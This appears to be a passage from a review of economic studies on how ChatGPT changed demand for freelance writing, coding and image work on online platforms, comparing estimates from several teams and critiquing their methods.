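The same fall in writing posts can therefore appear as a loss of between 12% and 34%. The 95% confidence interval for Hui's Poisson estimate runs from about −4% to −24%, which includes falls of both 12% and 21%, so the two studies do not contradict each other on writing.

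Several differences remain, and most would make Hui's estimate smaller. Hui's team had five months of data after ChatGPT's release, while Demirci's had eight, and clients were still adopting the tool. Hui's work records omit writers who had closed their accounts and include hourly jobs, for which Demirci and colleagues found a smaller loss. Counting hires rather than posts could make Hui's estimate smaller or larger. The platforms may also attract different clients, but this can't be checked while one of them is unnamed.

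Hui's earlier start date should also make the estimated loss smaller for image work. Hui's count models give losses of 5% and 3%, compared with 17% in the job posts, but the rough figure of 7% from the platform's totals would remove most of that difference.

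## Other platform studies, from 2023 to 2026

Two other teams counted job posts before and after ChatGPT's release, grouping them into far more skill clusters than Demirci and colleagues did. Both found large drops in posts for the work that ChatGPT does best, but one disagrees with the earlier studies about image work and the other about coding. Two later analyses of Upwork extend the evidence to 2026.

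### Losses in more detailed categories

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, collected data on 1.6 million job posts, including bids and payments, from a large, publicly traded platform for September 2021 to August 2023. They set aside posts with any image-related skill tag and used an algorithm to group the rest into 1,082 skill clusters by the meaning of their tags. They then matched each tag to the most similar of 774 occupations and gave it that occupation's score on an exposure index for language models. They counted a cluster as affected if its average score was above 0.4, the median for the occupations that matched at least one tag.

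About 85% of the clusters are above that threshold, because most work on the platform produces text or code. The comparison group is the other 165 clusters, which were typically about half the size of the affected ones.

| Monthly outcome in affected clusters | Log estimate | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Job posts | −0.221 | −20% |
| Bids | −0.168 | −15% |
| Bids per post | +0.138 | +15% |
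| Completed jobs | −0.102 | −10% |

Liu and colleagues read the log estimates directly as percentages, so they report a 22.1% fall in posts. Converted, the fall is 20%, almost the same as Demirci's 21% for writing, software and engineering. The two teams may have studied the same platform. Neither names it, but Liu's data contain 2,719 skill tags and Demirci's contain 2,712, over nearly the same two years. Bids per post look lower in Liu's data, so this isn't certain. If it is the same platform, Liu's result mainly shows that Demirci's doesn't depend on how Demirci's team grouped the posts.

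Two of Liu's checks strengthen the case that ChatGPT caused the fall in posts. A placebo test with a false release date of November 2021 gives an estimate of −0.020 for posts, compared with −0.068 in Demirci's version. When the team divided the clusters into thirds by exposure, posts fell by 23% in the most exposed third and 17% in the middle third, relative to the least exposed.

The estimate for completed jobs helps show how much paid work disappeared along with the posts, which post counts alone can't show. The team added one to every count before taking logarithms, which understates percentage losses, especially when counts are small. In a cluster with three completed jobs a month, a 13% loss would appear as −0.103, so the true fall in completed jobs was probably nearer 13% than 10%. That is still smaller than the fall in posts. Many of the missing posts would apparently never have led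 to a completed job, which is one reason to expect smaller losses in work records than in post counts.

The financial loss is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues report a 31.5% fall in payments and calculate that the platform lost about $10 million a year in transactions. But they took the logarithm of dollars plus one, and some clusters had months with no payments, so Chen and Roth's objection to such estimates applies.

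*Winners and losers of generative AI*, by Teutloff and colleagues, separates work that ChatGPT can replace from work that it speeds up. The team sorted more than 3 million posts from an unnamed platform based in the United States into 116 skill clusters. They called a cluster substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert, and complementary if the work still needed an expert but the model could at least halve the time it took. They had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, apply these definitions and overruled it where they disagreed. Of the clusters, 12 were substitutable (mostly writing and translation), 59 were complementary, and 45 were unaffected and serve as the comparison group. The team labelled the clusters in 2024, when ChatGPT's effect on writers was already well known, although they tried to consider only what the chatbot could do at its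 release.

Posts for substitutable work fell by 24% relative to unaffected work, which grew by 17%. The team subtracted 24 from 17 to get an absolute fall of 7%, but the changes should be multiplied (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89), which gives an absolute fall of about 11%.

Almost all of that loss was in short jobs. Substitutable jobs that clients expected to take up to three weeks fell by 25% relative to unaffected ones, and by about 16% in absolute terms. Jobs of three to nine weeks fell by 13% in relative terms, which was not statistically significant, and their absolute number barely changed. This fits the argument that a client can most easily replace a freelancer when the job is a single small task. Liu's results also fit this argument, with posts falling by 26% in low-budget clusters and 17% in high-budget ones.

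Losses also varied widely across the detailed writing clusters. Posts for "about us" pages fell by 59% and for real-estate copy by 52%, but blog writing, the largest of the affected clusters, fell by 20%. Translation between Western European languages fell by 23%, while fiction writing and editing did not decline significantly. Teutloff and colleagues caution that some clusters were already on different trends before ChatGPT, so the extremes are more informative than the exact ranking.

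Jobs disappeared faster than freelancers left. Applications per post for substitutable work rose by 22% relative to unaffected work, mainly because a similar number of applicants were competing for fewer posts. Liu and Demirci found the same pattern, with bids per post rising by 15% and 8.6% respectively.

### Did demand for coding fall?

Demirci's team found that software posts fell by 21%. Liu's results are similar, with posts falling by 18% in programming clusters and 21% in other affected clusters, a difference that is not statistically significant. Teutloff and colleagues placed most programming in the complementary group, where posts fell by a statistically insignificant 5% on average. Within that group, clusters for JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the basic languages of web pages, were among the programming clusters that declined most. Machine learning grew by 24% (29% in another passage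 of the article), and work on AI-powered chatbots grew by 179%.

Some of this disagreement comes from the categories. Demirci's team merged three programming clusters into one, so a decline in web development could hide growth in a small field such as chatbots. But the categories can't explain all of it, because Liu's clusters are even narrower than Teutloff's and still show a clear average fall. The platforms may also have differed. If Liu and Demirci studied the same one, the evidence covers two platforms, one where coding fell by about a fifth and another where it did better.

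Part of the gap between Hui's and Demirci's results on writing seemed to come from programmers in Hui's comparison group. If coding work held up on Upwork as it did on Teutloff's platform, those programmers account for less of the gap.

Freelancers kept bidding on coding work even as clients posted less of it. In Liu's data, bids fell by 8% in programming, compared with 21% in the other affected clusters. The number of newly registered bidders changed similarly in both, so the difference came from people already on the platform. Liu's team concludes that ChatGPT made it easier for them to move into programming. Existing programmers may also have bid more often because ChatGPT helped them finish jobs or write proposals faster.

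To test for such moves, Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid both before and after the release. They measured the share of programming tags in the jobs each person bid on. Among freelancers who had earned money on the platform before, those who had bid on affected work increased this share by 10.8 percentage points relative to those who had not. Among freelancers with no earlier earnings, it fell slightly. The team treats earlier earnings as a sign of skill and concludes that skilled freelancers led the move.

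But the earlier earners already had an average programming share of 39%. That average would rise whether a writer learned to code or a web developer stopped bidding on writing jobs. This may be why the result seems to conflict with *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, which found that highly skilled freelancers were less likely to move into other kinds of work.

Freelancers exposed to ChatGPT who did not move towards programming earned about 19% less than those in unaffected work, while those who did move had no significant loss. This doesn't show that a typical writer could have avoided the loss by learning to code, because the people who moved chose to do so and may have been better placed to succeed.

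Later Upwork figures suggest that coding demand was shifting between specialities. Chin and colleagues report that web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest drop of any category, while mobile development's share rose by 2.27 points, the largest gain. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) covers an earlier Upwork analysis, in which demand for repetitive coding dipped but freelancers in coding-heavy work earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. This could happen if clients stopped buying the simplest coding but kept paying experienced developers for the rest.

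### Did image generators reduce demand?

Liu's team analysed posts with image-related tags separately and found no significant effect. From July to November 2022, after image generators began opening to the public but before ChatGPT, these posts fell by 0.2% relative to the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval, about −8% to +8%, excludes the 13% fall that Demirci's main method gives for roughly the same months, but not the 6% fall from the same study's Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate.

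A second comparison starts from ChatGPT's release, in case publicity for the chatbot also drew clients to image tools. The estimated fall is 5%, with an interval from −11% to +1%. This probably understates the effect, because image generators were already spreading during five months of the "before" period.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the image tools were not yet powerful or general enough to affect much work. Their study and the one by Demirci's team both begin in July 2022, so the disagreement more likely comes from the comparison groups than from the start date. Demirci's comparison group included audio and video, which were growing as a share of the platform, while Liu's team used low-exposure work of all kinds. Liu's image group is also broad, because a single image-related tag was enough to put a post in it. A job to build a website with some Photoshop work would count, though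 DALL-E 2 could replace little of it.

Liu's results are compatible with the smaller estimates from the earlier studies, which are about 7% from the overall totals on Demirci's platform and 3–5% from Hui's count models. Most likely, image work declined modestly in the first year, by too little for Liu's method to distinguish from zero.

Teutloff's study provides a weaker check. Its comparison group includes graphic design because ChatGPT could not make pictures in 2022, and removing design barely changes the results. If design posts had collapsed, including them would have noticeably reduced the estimated loss for writers, unless there were too few design clusters to affect the estimate.

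By 2026, the effect appears to differ between types of image work. Art and illustration's share of Upwork posts fell by about 11% in a year, from 1.24% to 1.10%. Graphic, editorial and presentation design, a much larger category, fell by only about 1%.

### Demand after 2023

The studies that count posts end within nine months of ChatGPT's release, but Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each freelancer's line of work by the share of its tasks that would take half the time or less with a language model. Legal translation, among the most exposed, scored 0.80, compared with 0.20 for accounting and 0.02 for photography.

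After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed work fell by 7.0% relative to work with no exposure. The gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters, from April 2025 to March 2026, so the losses were still growing more than three years after the release, as models improved and more clients used them.

These percentages probably understate the loss, for the same reason that Hui's 2% does. The team measured demand as the logarithm of one plus a freelancer's contracts in a quarter, and 52% of the quarterly records are zero. The average of this measure is 0.646, so it would have fallen by about 0.065 if a random tenth of the quarters with work had become empty. The estimate behind the 7.0% is a fall of 0.0725, which by this reasoning means a loss of about 11% of contracts. The same rough calculation turns the 9.6% into about 16%. If freelancers instead had fewer contracts in each working quarter,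 the losses would be even larger.

The sample includes only freelancers who had a contract in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. It therefore excludes anyone who gave up and closed an account during those years. This gap is more serious than in Hui's data, which cover only the first five months. The sample also excludes people who joined after 2022, so the results cannot show whether newcomers found it harder to get started.

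Chin and colleagues cover all posts on Upwork, but only as shares of the total:

| Kind of work | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Change from a year earlier, percentage points | Relative change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | 7.81% | +2.27 | +41% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.41% | −0.10 | −20% |
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |

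Content writing's share fell by 31% in a single year, long after ChatGPT's release. A share can fall because other work is growing, so the number of posts did not necessarily fall by 31%.

The report also compares Upwork posts with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the conversations, over ten times its share of posts. To measure how common each of 63 kinds of work was in ChatGPT relative to Upwork, the researchers divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. For 43 of them, Upwork share changed as simple substitution would predict, falling if the work was relatively common in ChatGPT and rising if it was relatively uncommon. For the other 20, it moved in the opposite direction.

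OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so both companies benefit from the report's conclusion that businesses still need people to implement and deliver work. The report has no comparison group, and its baseline of early 2023 comes after ChatGPT's release, so it misses the first losses. Its figures are most useful for showing where demand went. AI-related posts had budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. Building chatbots and machine-learning models was still the largest group of tasks in these posts in 2025, but its share had fallen from 21.8% to 17.8% in two years as clients asked for AI in video production and marketing.

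### Skill, price and top freelancers

Siddiq and Zhang also examined whether clients had begun to choose freelancers differently. They trained a model to predict each freelancer's contracts from four kinds of information: self-description, education and work history, reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate. For each freelancer, they calculated how much each kind of information raised or lowered the prediction, averaged over every combination of the other three.

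In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of the three kinds of skill information fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. By the last four quarters, the fall had reached 10.1% and the rise 1.8%. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as clients caring less about skill and more about price, because AI makes freelancers' work more alike.

The first half of that interpretation is doubtful. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so when demand falls, at least some of them must fall too. Profiles also show what work a freelancer does, so if clients buy less translation, the word "translator" will predict fewer contracts in the model even if clients choose among translators exactly as before. The rise in price's contribution is more informative because it goes against the general decline.

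A separate test by Siddiq and Zhang is directly relevant to Hui's finding that top freelancers lost more. They compared the half of freelancers whose skills and reputation had predicted high demand before ChatGPT with the half whose skills and reputation had predicted low demand. The gap in demand between the two halves narrowed by an extra 6.2% in the most exposed work, and by 10.3% in the last four quarters.

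This agrees with Hui's result, but it has the same problem with zeros. Suppose the top half averaged 0.95 on the team's scale and the bottom half 0.35, and both then lost 11% of their contracts because some quarters that would have had work had none. The top half would fall by 0.105 and the bottom half by 0.039, narrowing the gap by 0.066. The study's estimate is −0.064. An equal proportional loss could therefore produce the whole result, so the study adds little evidence that top freelancers lost a larger share of their work. It does support the more cautious conclusion that a strong record did not protect them.

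The evidence on price is better. Demand in exposed work shifted towards freelancers with lower hourly rates, by a statistically insignificant 3.2% over the whole period and a significant 7.9% in the last four quarters. Freelancers with high rates were only slightly more likely to have strong profiles, so the price result does not simply repeat the skill result. The rates date from March 2026, and some freelancers may have cut theirs after losing work. But such cuts would have moved freelancers with falling demand into the lower-rate half and made the shift towards that half look smaller.
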